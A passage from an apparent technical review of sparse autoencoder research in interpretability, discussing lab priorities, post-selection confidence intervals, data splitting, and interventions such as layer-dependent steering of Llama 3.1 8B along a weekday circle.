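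Laboratories have drawn different conclusions. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority after evaluations like those above. Later that year, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described dictionary features as an entry point for discovering mechanisms and called for methods that also find other geometric structures.

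### Claims that need no true support

A researcher can always report how well a dictionary approximates activations for a stated number of active latents and kind of text. This is a claim about compression, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the atoms correspond to anything in the model.

Claims about prediction need more care, because a latent usually looks more predictive on the data used to select it than on new data. Berk and colleagues construct confidence intervals that remain valid after any selection procedure, even an informal one, and even if no candidate model is true. They make the intervals wide enough to cover every coefficient in every submodel at once. Depending on how the variables are correlated, the width grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p. For p = 512 candidates, those are about 2.5 and 23, so the intervals can be very wide.

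Splitting the data is usually simpler. Researchers can choose latents on one half of the texts and estimate their coefficients on the other. Bühlmann and van de Geer explain that this works even when the linear model is wrong, if the texts are random draws from one population, because both halves then share the same target projection. The usual standard error formula is no longer valid, but they give a corrected one.

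Interventions support stronger claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and the higher levels require an intervention. If we add a vector at a given layer and measure the effect on a given set of prompts, that effect is a fact about the model even if the vector isn't a feature.

Researchers can still misinterpret that effect. An earlier study steered Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle at layer 28, near the output, and the model's answers changed smoothly, as if the circle were continuous. Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 on the same prompts, and the answers changed in steps, shifting little near each day and rapidly in between.
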